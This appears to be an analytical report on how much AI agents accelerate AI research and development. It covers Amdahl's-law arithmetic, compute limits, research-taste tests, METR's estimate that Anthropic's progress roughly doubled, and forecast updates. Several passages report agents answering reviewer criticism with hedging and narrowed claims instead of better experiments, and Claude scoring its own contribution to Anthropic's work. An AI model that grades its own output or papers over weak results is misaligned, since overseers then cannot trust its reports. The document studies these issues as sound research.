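| Work | How a company checks the result | Likeness to the builds |
|---|---|---|
| Internal tools with a clear specification | Run the tests | Close |
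| A faster version of a working experiment | Compare its output with the slow version's and time both | Close |
| Prompts and harnesses | Score them on a cheap benchmark | Close, though good ideas matter more |
| Speeding up a full-size training run | Train for long enough to see whether the model suffers | Partial |
| Training environments and data | Judge their quality, or train a model on them | Unclear |
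| New training methods and model designs | Run experiments, some of them very large | Slight |
| Interpreting results | Weigh the evidence and repeat doubtful experiments | Slight |

An agent that speeds up a working experiment has a reference implementation, just as the compiler's agents had GCC. Anthropic tests each new Claude model on a task of this kind. The model must make the training code for a small AI model run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. The starting code left a lot of room for improvement, so real training runs are unlikely to speed up 52 times, but the results are still useful for comparing models.

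Optimising a full-size training run involves similar coding, but some changes affect what the model learns. For example, engineers can save time by letting parts of the run go ahead without waiting for one another. This may make the model slightly worse, and they can only find out by training it.

Training environments, the tasks and scoring programs that companies use for reinforcement learning, are harder to classify. Agents can write them in bulk, but it isn't easy to verify that an environment is sound. Greenblatt doesn't know how much harm flawed environments do if they make up a fairly large share of the total. If they do little harm, agents could already take over a lot of this work.

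### Expensive experiments

Unlike a compiler test, a large training experiment can tie up chips for weeks when other researchers also want them, so the company has to choose which experiments to run.

Suppose a company has enough chips for 20 large experiments a year and one idea in ten works, so it gets two improvements a year. If agents write the code for each experiment in an hour instead of a month, the company still gets two, because it still has chips for only 20 experiments. If it chose its ideas better, so that one in four worked, it would get five.

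Training a model to make such choices is also hard, because every practice attempt would require running an experiment. At $100,000 an experiment, a thousand attempts would cost $100 million. Greenblatt thinks reinforcement learning at the full cost of real research generally won't be practical, but that models might learn to use resources well on smaller tasks and carry the skill over to larger ones.

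Results from small experiments don't always hold at a larger scale, which limits their use as a substitute for large ones. Anthropic's agents worked on an open problem in AI safety, whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. A score of 0% meant the strong model did no better than its weak supervisor, and 100% meant it did as well as if trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23% in a week. The agents reached 97% after 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000. They designed every experiment themselves, though people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric. But the result didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

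Some improvements may also not show up in small experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that pretraining algorithms have improved 1.5-fold a year for small models and 2.5-fold a year for the largest. An agent that tested only small models would miss some of the improvement in large ones.

### The bottleneck arithmetic

If coding takes up a share p of a researcher's time and becomes s times faster, while everything else takes as long as before, the researcher's speedup is:

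speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)

If coding takes half the time on a job and becomes 20 times as fast, the whole job goes 1 / (0.5 + 0.5 / 20) = 1.9 times as fast. Even if coding took no time, the job would go only twice as fast. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. It already affects Anthropic, whose agents now write code faster than people can review it.

Modest help with the rest of the job would save more time than any further speedup in coding. If thinking, planning and reading results also went 1.5 times faster, the overall speedup would rise from 1.9 to 2.8.

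Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, argues that the effect of AI on a field depends on the share of tasks it performs, how productive it is at them, and how strong the bottlenecks are. Applying Amdahl's law assumes that every piece of research needs the same mix of coding and other work, which implies a very strong bottleneck. In practice, researchers change what they do when code becomes easy to produce. They might build a tool to explore their data, or run five variants of an experiment instead of deliberating over which one to run.

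Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, used Anthropic's code output to estimate how much the work beyond coding matters. In the second quarter of 2026, the company's contributors each merged 8 times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. If research needed code and other work in fixed proportions, a researcher who no longer had to spend half the day coding could do at most twice as much of everything else, and would need only twice as much code. So either code can partly replace other work, or a lot of the new code has little value.

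Kwa assumes that coding used to take half of a researcher's time and that researchers now divide their time in the best way. The model then gives:

researcher speedup = (½ × s^(σ − 1) + ½)^(1 / (σ − 1))

Here σ measures how easily code can replace other work. At σ = 0 it can't, and the formula reduces to Amdahl's law. As σ approaches 1, the speedup approaches the square root of s. Each row below shows, for a different assumed σ, how much faster coding must have become for code output to grow eightfold.

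| σ | Coding speedup per hour | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 | 17% | 2.7 |
| 1 | 8 | 50% | 2.8 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.9 |

The researcher speedup is almost the same in every row. If code is a poor replacement for other work, researchers spend less time coding, so coding must have become much faster to explain the eightfold growth. A smaller coding speedup is enough if code is a good replacement, because researchers then spend more time coding.

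The result changes more if the new code is wordier or less valuable than the old. In an earlier METR trial, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines on tasks where they could use AI. Agents also write code that nobody would have bothered to write by hand. A colleague of Kwa's suggested that the new code might be 1.5 times as wordy as the old and that about half of it might have very little value. If so, the real growth in code would be about 2.7-fold, and with σ = 1 the researcher speedup would be only 1.6.

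Kwa estimates a factor of about 2.5 from coding agents alone. By Greenblatt's formula, this would make research progress about 1.7 times faster if computing power stayed the same. The estimate supports the claim that the limit of 2 can be exceeded, but it doesn't show that researchers could leave the other half of the job to agents.

### Many cheap experiments instead of good judgement

A company can sometimes make up for poor judgement by trying more things. Suppose one in five of an expert's ideas works, but only one in fifty of an agent's. If each experiment costs $100, the expert needs $500 of experiments for each success and the agent needs $5,000. The company might pay the extra $4,500 to save the expert's time. But if each experiment costs $1 million, using the agent adds $45 million to the cost of each success.

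Greenblatt describes a deliberately extreme case in which agents complete easy-to-check software tasks a trillion times faster and more cheaply than people but are no better than today's agents at anything else. He expects AI research would still accelerate massively, probably by a very different route from today's, such as running huge numbers of small experiments. More realistically, he thinks a lot of current progress comes from fairly uninteresting research, and very fast engineers with mediocre taste would speed it up a lot. People would still supply the ideas, but agents could do months of human work on large parts of a project.

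Anthropic makes a similar argument. Ideas as important as the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, arrive years apart. In the years between, researchers mostly scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again, which agents already do well. Even if Claude never developed good research taste, each researcher could direct far more work.

This is a good argument that research will get faster, but people would still choose the directions, so AI R&D would not be fully automated.

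### Research taste

In April 2026, Greenblatt thought that agents, at the rate they were then improving, would take at least several years to match top human experts at using expensive resources. Later evidence suggests agents are catching up faster on some kinds of judgement than on others.

Anthropic examined 129 moments in real research sessions when a researcher had taken a wrong turn. It showed Claude models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model's suggestion was better than the researcher's choice. It preferred Opus 4.5's suggestion 51% of the time and Mythos Preview's 64% of the time. On 127 other moments, when the researcher had made a strong choice, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. Because Anthropic selected the first set for the researchers'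 mistakes, the 64% doesn't show that Claude has better judgement than Anthropic's staff, and the improvement between models is more meaningful.

In preliminary results from P-Zero Research, which tests AI models for research taste, Claude Opus 5 matched human experts on tasks with checkable answers. This is evidence against a general delay of several years. But the same model did little better than guessing in a test without checkable answers. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models which of two proposals for AI safety research was better and compared their answers with the preferences of experienced researchers. The paper estimates that another researcher would agree with those preferences 77% of the time. Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time, and Opus 5 near 50%.

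There were only 92 pairs, so each model's score could be off by about 10 percentage points. The answer key is also a matter of opinion. Researchers' estimated agreement was just 53% before they discussed the proposals, and Baig and colleagues kept only preferences that researchers felt strongly about after discussion. A model might disagree with these researchers and turn out to be right. *TastyBench* instead used how quickly papers gain citations as its answer key. Frontier models were quite bad at predicting this, but citations may be a poor measure of taste too.

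*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes a longer test, in which agents worked on the central research questions of two unpublished papers. Because the papers were unpublished, the agents couldn't look up the answers. Each agent ran Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for tokens and further credits for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers graded the agents' papers as they would grade submissions to a leading conference. They gave them scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

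The agents had no trouble with the engineering. They fixed faults on rented machines and ran hundreds of experiments without help. Of the 11 colleagues who made predictions, 9 had expected the agents to get stuck on errors. The agents' first hypotheses were also reasonable and resembled the authors' early ideas.

The agents did much worse once those hypotheses failed. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after 5. The other used small experiments to reject six approaches within 14 hours, then argued that no method of the kind it was looking for could work. An AI reviewer built into the setup never accepted a draft and found many of the faults that the human graders later found. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of designing better experiments. They finished with more than half of their token budgets unused.

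The agents had received much of the criticism they needed, so the problem seems to be that they didn't act on it. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's harness and saw most of the same problems, although this agent used its whole token budget in just over two days.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that AI had written them. The team, which includes Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, also discloses that some of its leading members are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into a runaway superintelligence. The team could not test Anthropic's strongest model, Fable 5, because Anthropic had deliberately limited what it could do in frontier AI research. Conference papers must also be new and interesting, while an AI company may be content with a dull change that makes its model better. The test is strong evidence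 that those agents couldn't run an open-ended project alone, but it is weaker evidence that AI companies need many such projects.

Choosing the question is harder still. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), a coding agent picked its own questions and carried five through to finished papers. AI reviewers rated the papers good enough or borderline for a workshop but not good enough for a main conference, and gave them low marks for novelty and generality. The results in a finished paper may also be unsound. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, found that the makers of such systems released code more often than evidence that the systems' claims were correct.

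### New ideas in mathematics

Greenblatt's agents made only days of progress on a research task that was easy to check but needed good ideas. Since then, evidence has emerged from mathematics that agents can succeed at this kind of work.

In June 2026, the best model solved 6 of the 10 problems in First Proof, a set of research problems that models had not seen before. Castelvecchi (2026) reported in *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* that AI still fell short of top mathematicians. Three months later, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). About 10,000 agents took 88 hours to find a computer-checked proof that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force.

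Andreas Maier's *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026) describes a second result. In November, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that multiplying two very large n-by-n grids of numbers, a basic operation in computing, can be done in about n^2.25 steps and no fewer. Decades of work had lowered the best known exponent from 3 to about 2.37, and many researchers had expected the true exponent to be 2.

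This work is easy to check because a proof checker can verify a formal proof. But the agents had no published proof to copy, and many experts had expected a different exponent for matrix multiplication. The results show that work can be easy to check and still need new ideas, and that agents can sometimes find them. Live Science reports a dispute over credit for the Navier–Stokes proof, which doesn't affect the matrix multiplication result. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of Buckmaster's unpublished work, which OpenAI denies having seen.

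The agents did not have to decide what to prove, because mathematicians had stated both problems long before. According to First Proof's creators, as cited in Anthropic (2026), most modern research consists of working out what the question is. Hints can also make it unclear how much credit a model deserves for an answer. One solution to a First Proof problem came after a person had told the model which type of argument to try.

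The agents also needed no expensive experiments. If all 10,000 agents worked on Navier–Stokes for the full 88 hours, they put in 880,000 hours, or about a century of continuous work. They could try many approaches that failed, because each attempt used only tokens. An AI company that tested as many ideas for training a large model would need a training run for each one. The proofs therefore weaken the claim that agents lack ideas much more than they weaken the claim that agents would waste expensive experiments.

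### Scarce computing power

Even agents with excellent ideas would have to wait for chips to test them. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* presents this objection in a dialogue, where a sceptic argues that AI companies have to run experiments to learn what works. Agents can make each experiment more efficient, but only to a limited extent. After that, ideas keep getting harder to find, each improvement takes more experiments, and progress slows unless the company gets more chips.

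Experiments already use most of the available computing power. According to an estimate cited by Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI used only about 10% of its research and development computing in 2024 for final training runs and the rest for experiments.

If the sceptic is right, AI labour mostly brings forward the easy gains. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an agent that optimises an algorithm to a robot in an orchard. The robot quickly picks the apples it can reach, and then adding more robots of the same height helps little. They cite the AI researchers Andrej Karpathy and Nathan Lambert, the mathematician Terence Tao, and Greenblatt among those who had observed that agents pick only low-hanging fruit. Cunningham and Shetty wrote this in April, before OpenAI published its proofs.

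METR (2026) compared the cost-effectiveness of people and agents on the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. It calculated an "expenditure horizon", the budget above which people become more cost-effective than agents. The Decoder reports that some models had horizons in the low thousands of dollars, compared with about $250,000 of human effort in total. Each further 1% improvement costs very roughly $2,500 in human labour, so a few thousand dollars of that labour buys a gain of one or two per cent. METR had not tested Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Opus 5.

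METR (2026) notes that new models seem to help most when spending is high, where they reach scores that an earlier model could hardly have reached at any price. Progress might then come in jumps, one with each generation of models. The speedup in research would depend on the size and frequency of these jumps.

Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts" for a related reason, Amdahl's law applied to algorithms. Suppose training a model has two stages that cost the same, and agents can improve only one of them. If they make that stage 20 times cheaper, the whole process becomes only 1.9 times cheaper, and the other stage then limits further savings. Some improvements also have a maximum. If code uses chips at 50% of their potential, it can become at most twice as efficient.

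*Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* responds to the computing-power objection by describing a laboratory with the same total computing power as a real one but far fewer researchers and much less time. Anyone who expects this laboratory to make much less progress thinks that labour matters even when computing power is fixed, and should expect a laboratory with a vast, fast staff of AI researchers to make much more. The analogy is useful but doesn't fully answer the objection, because the first hundred researchers may add far more than the next ten thousand. Epoch AI has published a related argument that forecasts should consider how much research effort a field can use at once, as well as how much is available.

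Better judgement about which ideas to test could also get more out of each chip. Cunningham (2025), in *Landscape Shrouded in Clouds*, explains that if good ideas were scattered at random, intelligence would not help and a company could only test one after another. If they follow a pattern, AI could learn it and skip many of the failures. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes* (2025) suggests that there is a pattern. An AI system was more accurate than experts in language processing at predicting which research ideas would work. Unlike the system, people often favoured mathematically complex ideas that turned out to be ineffective.

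Nobody has good measurements of how far labour can replace computing power in AI research. Cunningham and colleagues instead estimate how much AI would have to help for progress to keep accelerating with no extra people or chips. They use Epoch AI's index of model capabilities, on which Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7. In their model, each extra point would have to raise research effort by more than 15%.

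Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each point has actually raised productivity by about 9%. Claude models gained 16 points from February 2025 to Opus 4.8, and Anthropic's researchers reported a fourfold gain in productivity. If AI was no help at the start, each point multiplied productivity by 4^(1/16), or about 1.09. The fourfold figure is probably too high, in which case the true gain per point is even further below the threshold. But 9% is an average over the whole period, and Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point is rising. If the entire fourfold gain had come in the last 8 points, each of those would have added about 19%.

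Acceleration might also be confined to work that is easy to check. Agents could become much better at optimising algorithms, and so speed up the search for better ones, without improving as quickly at anything else. Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that automating AI research would not be enough to produce superintelligence. Cunningham and colleagues think narrow acceleration is more likely than broad acceleration in the near term. However, they leave open the possibility that a narrow system might discover a method that helps with everything, such as a way for models to keep learning from a few examples while in use.

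## Measured speedup inside AI companies

Forecasters use the builds to estimate how much AI will speed up AI research. By late 2026, they also had direct measurements of that speedup, most of them from Anthropic. The published figures vary from 1.04 to 12, largely because they measure different things.

### Code, coding speed and research progress

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic published three figures that seem to contradict one another. Its contributors merged 8 times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Its staff reported that AI made them four times as productive. The document released with Mythos Preview stated that AI fell well short of doubling the company's pace of progress.

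All three could be correct. Suppose a researcher used to spend four hours a day writing 100 lines of code, and can now write them in one hour with an agent's help. Coding is now four times as fast. If the researcher still codes for four hours a day, code output rises fourfold, to 400 lines. But if half of that code goes into charts and tools that nobody would have missed, useful code has only doubled. The researcher's experiments still wait in the same queue for chips, so the team may find only 20% more ways to improve its models.

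Kwa (2026) gives examples of barely useful code from METR, such as a diagram of the dependencies between all the tasks in a project and a complete reworking of a project's statistics for one check. A commenter on Kwa's analysis reports that easier coding lets people test more product ideas, but that they find good ones about as often as before.

Code output is still useful for tracking change over time. At Anthropic, it was 2.5 times its old level in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second. Kwa doubts that wordier code explains most of this growth, because AI was already writing most of the code when the growth began and later models don't seem much wordier.

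When researchers work faster, research speeds up by less, because they don't get more chips for experiments. Kwa calculates that researchers would have to work about 3.5 times as fast to double the pace of research.

### Self-reports and experiments

The fourfold figure comes from a poll of about 130 employees on Slack, a workplace chat service. METR (2026) ran a more careful survey of 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, and asked about speed and value separately. For speed, it asked how long people's tasks would have taken without AI. For value, one question was how many months they would have needed without AI to deliver work as valuable as last month's. The median answer was 3x for speed and between 1.4x and 2x for value, depending on how the value question was worded. METR suspects that people answering ordinary productivity surveys think about speed, which overstates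 the gain if AI has drawn them towards tasks that are quick but not very important.

Even the answers about value may be too high. Seven people put their gain at tenfold or more on at least two of the value questions. METR could inspect public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gain. METR's own employees, who know how badly people judge their own speedup, gave the lowest answers of any group. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, so enthusiasts may be over-represented.

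Experiments can measure speedup without relying on people's impressions. In early 2025, METR had 16 open-source developers work on real tasks and randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI. The developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them about 20% slower. In a second study, which METR reported in February 2026, AI sped developers up by a factor of 1.04 to 1.2.

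METR thinks the newer figures are too low. Kwa explains that by then, developers preferred working with AI so strongly that METR could no longer run a proper trial. People are most likely to refuse to work without AI on the tasks where it helps them most, and a trial that leaves out those tasks will underestimate the benefit. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take 3 hours by hand. AI makes five of them 3 times as fast and the others 1.1 times as fast. All ten take 30 hours without AI and about 19 with it, a speedup of 1.6. If the developer keeps the first five out of the trial to avoid having to do them by hand, METR will measure a speedup of 1.1.

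These results are consistent with anything from almost no gain to a doubling or more for a typical developer in early 2026. They are even less informative about Anthropic, where staff have stronger models and far more tokens. Anthropic has also relied too heavily on its own surveys. Its February risk report used one to support the claim that Claude Opus 4.6 could not automate research. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion, mostly because of other evidence, but found that the survey had too few respondents and overly coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

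In informal Slack emoji polls in October, Anthropic's staff said that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast on average. METR treated this as very loose evidence.

### How much of the work Claude leads

In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude performs. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced the index, along with figures on how Anthropic oversees its agents and divides its computing power.

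The index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from level 0, where AI plays no part in a task, to level 5, where AI does the task alone. At level 4, AI leads, meaning it does most of the task from a general instruction while a person supervises. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from its work records, Slack messages and other documents from July 2026. Anthropic sorted them into a tree with 542 branches, 378 of them at the finest level of detail. Claude then investigated how staff carry out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the level.

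By this measure, Claude led about 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. It was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work, but it did none of the measured work fully autonomously.

The growth within six months is the most striking result, but the cut-off between levels may exaggerate it. If Claude was already close to leading many kinds of task in February, a modest improvement could have moved many of them past the cut-off at once, much as small gains in the pass rate suddenly produce finished programs. The task list also dates from July, so it probably includes work that people took on only because agents had made it easy. Claude is also grading its own work, though Anthropic plans to bring in evaluators from several outside organisations to monitor figures like these, which would help with that problem.

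The 26% can't be converted into a speedup, because the index is consistent with more than one. Suppose 26% is the share of staff time that this work used to take, and Claude's part now takes people no time. If everything else takes as long as before, the staff are 1 / 0.74 = 1.35 times as fast. If the other 74% has also become twice as fast, they are 2.7 times as fast.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

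METR came closest to measuring research progress itself. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) notes that the evaluators saw scores for unreleased models but did not ask to use the models.

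The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast these scores rose between March 2024 and October 2025 with how fast they have risen since.

| Estimate | New pace as a multiple of the old |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 |
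| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

Anthropic's models improved at 1.9 times the old pace, gaining about as much in one year as they would previously have gained in two. The confidence interval understates the real uncertainty because it accounts only for errors in each model's score, not for the choice of which models to include.

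The range in the second row is so wide because a point on the index has no natural size. Suppose a company's best model scores 100, then 110 a year later and 130 a year after that. The second gain is twice as large as the first only if the index is right about how much harder the hard tasks are than the easy ones. If tasks at 110 and 130 are only half as far apart in difficulty as the index assumes, the two gains were equal and progress did not accelerate. Brinsa reports that most of the alternative assumptions fitted METR's data about equally well, so we can't tell from the scores alone which is right.

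METR gives two possible reasons why the figure is lower, at 1.4, when other developers' models are included. The index may have understated the capabilities of Anthropic's earlier models, which would make the later rise look too steep. Or other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks than Anthropic does.

The newer unreleased models make it hard to argue that Mythos Preview was a single jump and that the pace was otherwise unchanged. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that one could argue this from the public models alone. dprkay (2026) replotted the scores in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that they also fit a jump at Mythos Preview followed by a pace 1.63 times the earlier one.

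METR's judgement that the speedup is about 2 also rests on evidence that Anthropic redacted. Bot Mutiny says the redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, important intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check, but argued that the details could show other companies how to go faster. Not everyone on METR's team agreed with the conclusion. Midway through the work, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety.

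METR limits its conclusion to well-specified tasks, since benchmarks mostly have clear answers. The builds have the same limitation. Progress on such tasks could speed up while progress in choosing research directions remains slow.

### What caused the acceleration

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, and that other factors were more important in late 2025. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, and now try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on how much of the acceleration was due to AI.

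If Anthropic's pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, then without AI the pace would be 1.2 times the old one. AI's own contribution is therefore a factor of 2 / 1.2, or about 1.7, rather than 2.

Estimates of how much faster the researchers must be working depend heavily on the model. In Greenblatt's formula, a third of AI progress comes from larger training runs, so AI progress rises by a factor of 1.7 only if research goes about twice as fast, which requires labour to speed up about 3.5 times. Cotra's estimate is much higher, at about 10. She reasons that AI progress comes from better algorithms and more training compute, and since compute has not been growing any faster than before, algorithms must be improving perhaps 2 to 3 times as fast. She assumes that labour and computing power matter about equally in finding better algorithms, so labour must have sped up by the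 square of that, or 4 to 9 times. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, which raises the figure to about 10. She notes that this agrees surprisingly well with the 12 from the Slack polls, but the agreement is weak support because people have misjudged their own speedup so badly before.

A rival explanation is that the speedup came from large-scale reinforcement learning, not from AI's help. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of short posts begun in 2024, points out that OpenAI's models also began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models trained with large-scale reinforcement learning. Coding agents were too weak then to have caused the change. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025. On this view, each company sped up once, when it got large-scale reinforcement learning to work, and Anthropic did so later than OpenAI.

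This fits METR's view that factors other than AI played a large part in late 2025. METR disagrees with it about why the models are still improving so quickly a year later, and its reasons are among the material Anthropic removed. Future scores should help separate the two explanations. A change in training methods would probably lead to a faster but steady pace. If AI is the cause, the pace should keep rising as the models get better, unless shortages of chips or good ideas cancel the gain.

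### The August risk report

In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was making its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). METR read the private version of the risk report, which was less definite. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate of the speedup was just below 2x. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered a figure above 2x plausible. METR calculated from one of Anthropic's main indicators that the pace had risen by a factor of 1.97.

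As Cotra describes Anthropic's safety policy, the company reaches a threshold when its models improve twice as fast as their fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause of the speedup. In November, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" this condition, and Cotra thinks it already has. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold.

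A forecaster can learn little from whether the figure was 1.97 or 2. Reasonable analyses give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, so no available measurement can establish whether Anthropic's speedup had reached 2.

### OpenAI's pretraining loss

OpenAI published a different kind of evidence in November. A model's pretraining loss, or log-perplexity, is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model assigned to the token that came next in a text. The loss is 0.69 if the model always assigns the right token a probability of 50%, and 0.51 if it always assigns 60%.

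OpenAI reported the loss for 13 models, going back to GPT-3.5, on part of its own code that it had kept out of training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fitted two straight lines to the figures. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. The typical probability that a model assigns to the correct token rises by about 2% a year at the old pace and about 17% at the new one.

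OpenAI's research did not necessarily become seven times as fast. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that the company failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then solved its problems. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had described the model released around the time of the break as two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI could then apply these improvements together and train larger models with the computing power it had accumulated.

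By a rough calculation, nine months at the new pace lower the loss by about 0.12, which would have taken more than five years at the old pace. Two years of delayed progress at the old pace would account for only 0.044. But if pretraining was in trouble, the old pace was itself unusually slow, and the backlog could have been much larger, so gw's explanation is still possible. If it is right, the loss should soon start falling more slowly again, because a backlog can be cleared only once.

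Loss also leaves out much of what makes a model useful. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's loss curve and stressed that loss doesn't reflect what models gain from reinforcement learning. For example, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, as Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*.

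OpenAI's loss shows a sharp break in 2026, but two indexes of overall capability do not. METR has suggested that this may be because models differ in how much they gain from producing more tokens before they answer, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). This is still only a hypothesis.

The record may matter most for research taste. In April, Greenblatt suspected that taste comes mainly from pretraining and thought that pretraining might advance unusually fast in 2026, as it then did at OpenAI. If he is right about where taste comes from, one of his main reasons for expecting slower automation is now weaker. But OpenAI measured how well its models predict code, and nobody has shown that a model that predicts code better also chooses better experiments.

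### Do the builds still matter?

Forecasters who have measurements of how much AI is speeding up research today, such as METR's estimate for Anthropic, gain little by also inferring the speedup from autonomous builds such as a compiler. The builds were not a good guide to the speedup. Greenblatt knew about them and had moved his forecast dates earlier because of them, yet Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Either the builds contained little information about the speedup or Greenblatt interpreted them too cautiously.

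The measurements support the broader claim that long builds were a sign of models improving in general, though less firmly than the figure of 2 suggests. The builds and the benchmark scores behind METR's figure both come from tasks with clear answers, so we would also expect both results if agents succeed mainly on tasks that are easy to check.

Neither the speedup nor the loss shows how close research is to running without people, because a company could double its pace while a person still directed every project. Anthropic's index is more direct evidence, and it found no fully autonomous work. METR likewise found that AI could not yet make very significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though researchers described "signs of life". The builds add evidence of agents working for days without help, though on software rather than research. They are also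 easier to inspect, since anyone can compile a program with Carlini's compiler, while the best evidence about Anthropic's research remains secret.

Better models made the C compiler possible and probably also sped up Anthropic's research, so a forecaster who has already moved their dates because of METR's findings should move them much less because of the builds, to avoid counting the same improvement twice. A company could produce more informative evidence by letting agents run some of its research projects for a month without human direction and comparing the results with those of similar projects that people direct.

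## How the builds enter quantitative forecasts, and how past forecasts fared

Greenblatt weighed the builds by judgement. The AI Futures Project runs a computer model of AI development, and its forecasters then adjust the model's dates. A build can change such a forecast only by changing the model's inputs or the forecasters' adjustments.

Much of the model concerns effective compute, which is the computing power used to train an AI multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. A company that makes its algorithms twice as efficient doubles its effective compute without buying more chips. The forecasters project how fast effective compute will grow and estimate how much of it an Automated Coder would need. Nobody can observe that requirement, so they infer it from a trend they can observe. Until August 2026, they used only the trend in time horizons.

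### The April update

In April 2026, the AI Futures Project moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid 2028, and Eli Lifland's from early 2032 to mid 2030. The two had switched to METR's newer task suite and added results for Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. Both also assumed faster growth, cutting their median doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 for Kokotajlo and 4.5 for Lifland.

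Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 impressed him. The group didn't cite any build in its published reasons, although Carlini had described the C compiler two months earlier. The compiler may have contributed to Kokotajlo's impression of the model, but if so, it affected the forecast through his judgement rather than as data.

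A rough calculation shows how much that judgement could matter. The writer Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, put Opus 4.6's 80% horizon at about one hour. A working year is about 2,000 hours, so the horizon has to double 11 times to reach one year and 12.6 times to reach three. At a steady pace, this takes:

| Required 80% horizon | Doubling every 5.5 months | Doubling every 4 months |
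|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 69 months | 50 months |
| 1 year | 60 months | 44 months |

The lower requirement shortens the forecast by 6 to 9 months, and the faster doubling shortens it by 16 to 19. Even if the compiler had been Kokotajlo's only reason for lowering the requirement, it would explain at most about a third of the total change.

A build would also be a weak reason to lower the required horizon. Kokotajlo presumably thought that if a model with a one-hour horizon was already so capable, an Automated Coder could manage with a shorter horizon than he had assumed. But to qualify as an Automated Coder, a system has to be more valuable to a company than its entire engineering staff, some of whom do work that is hard to check. Agents have much shorter horizons on that work than on builds.

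### How much one assumption matters
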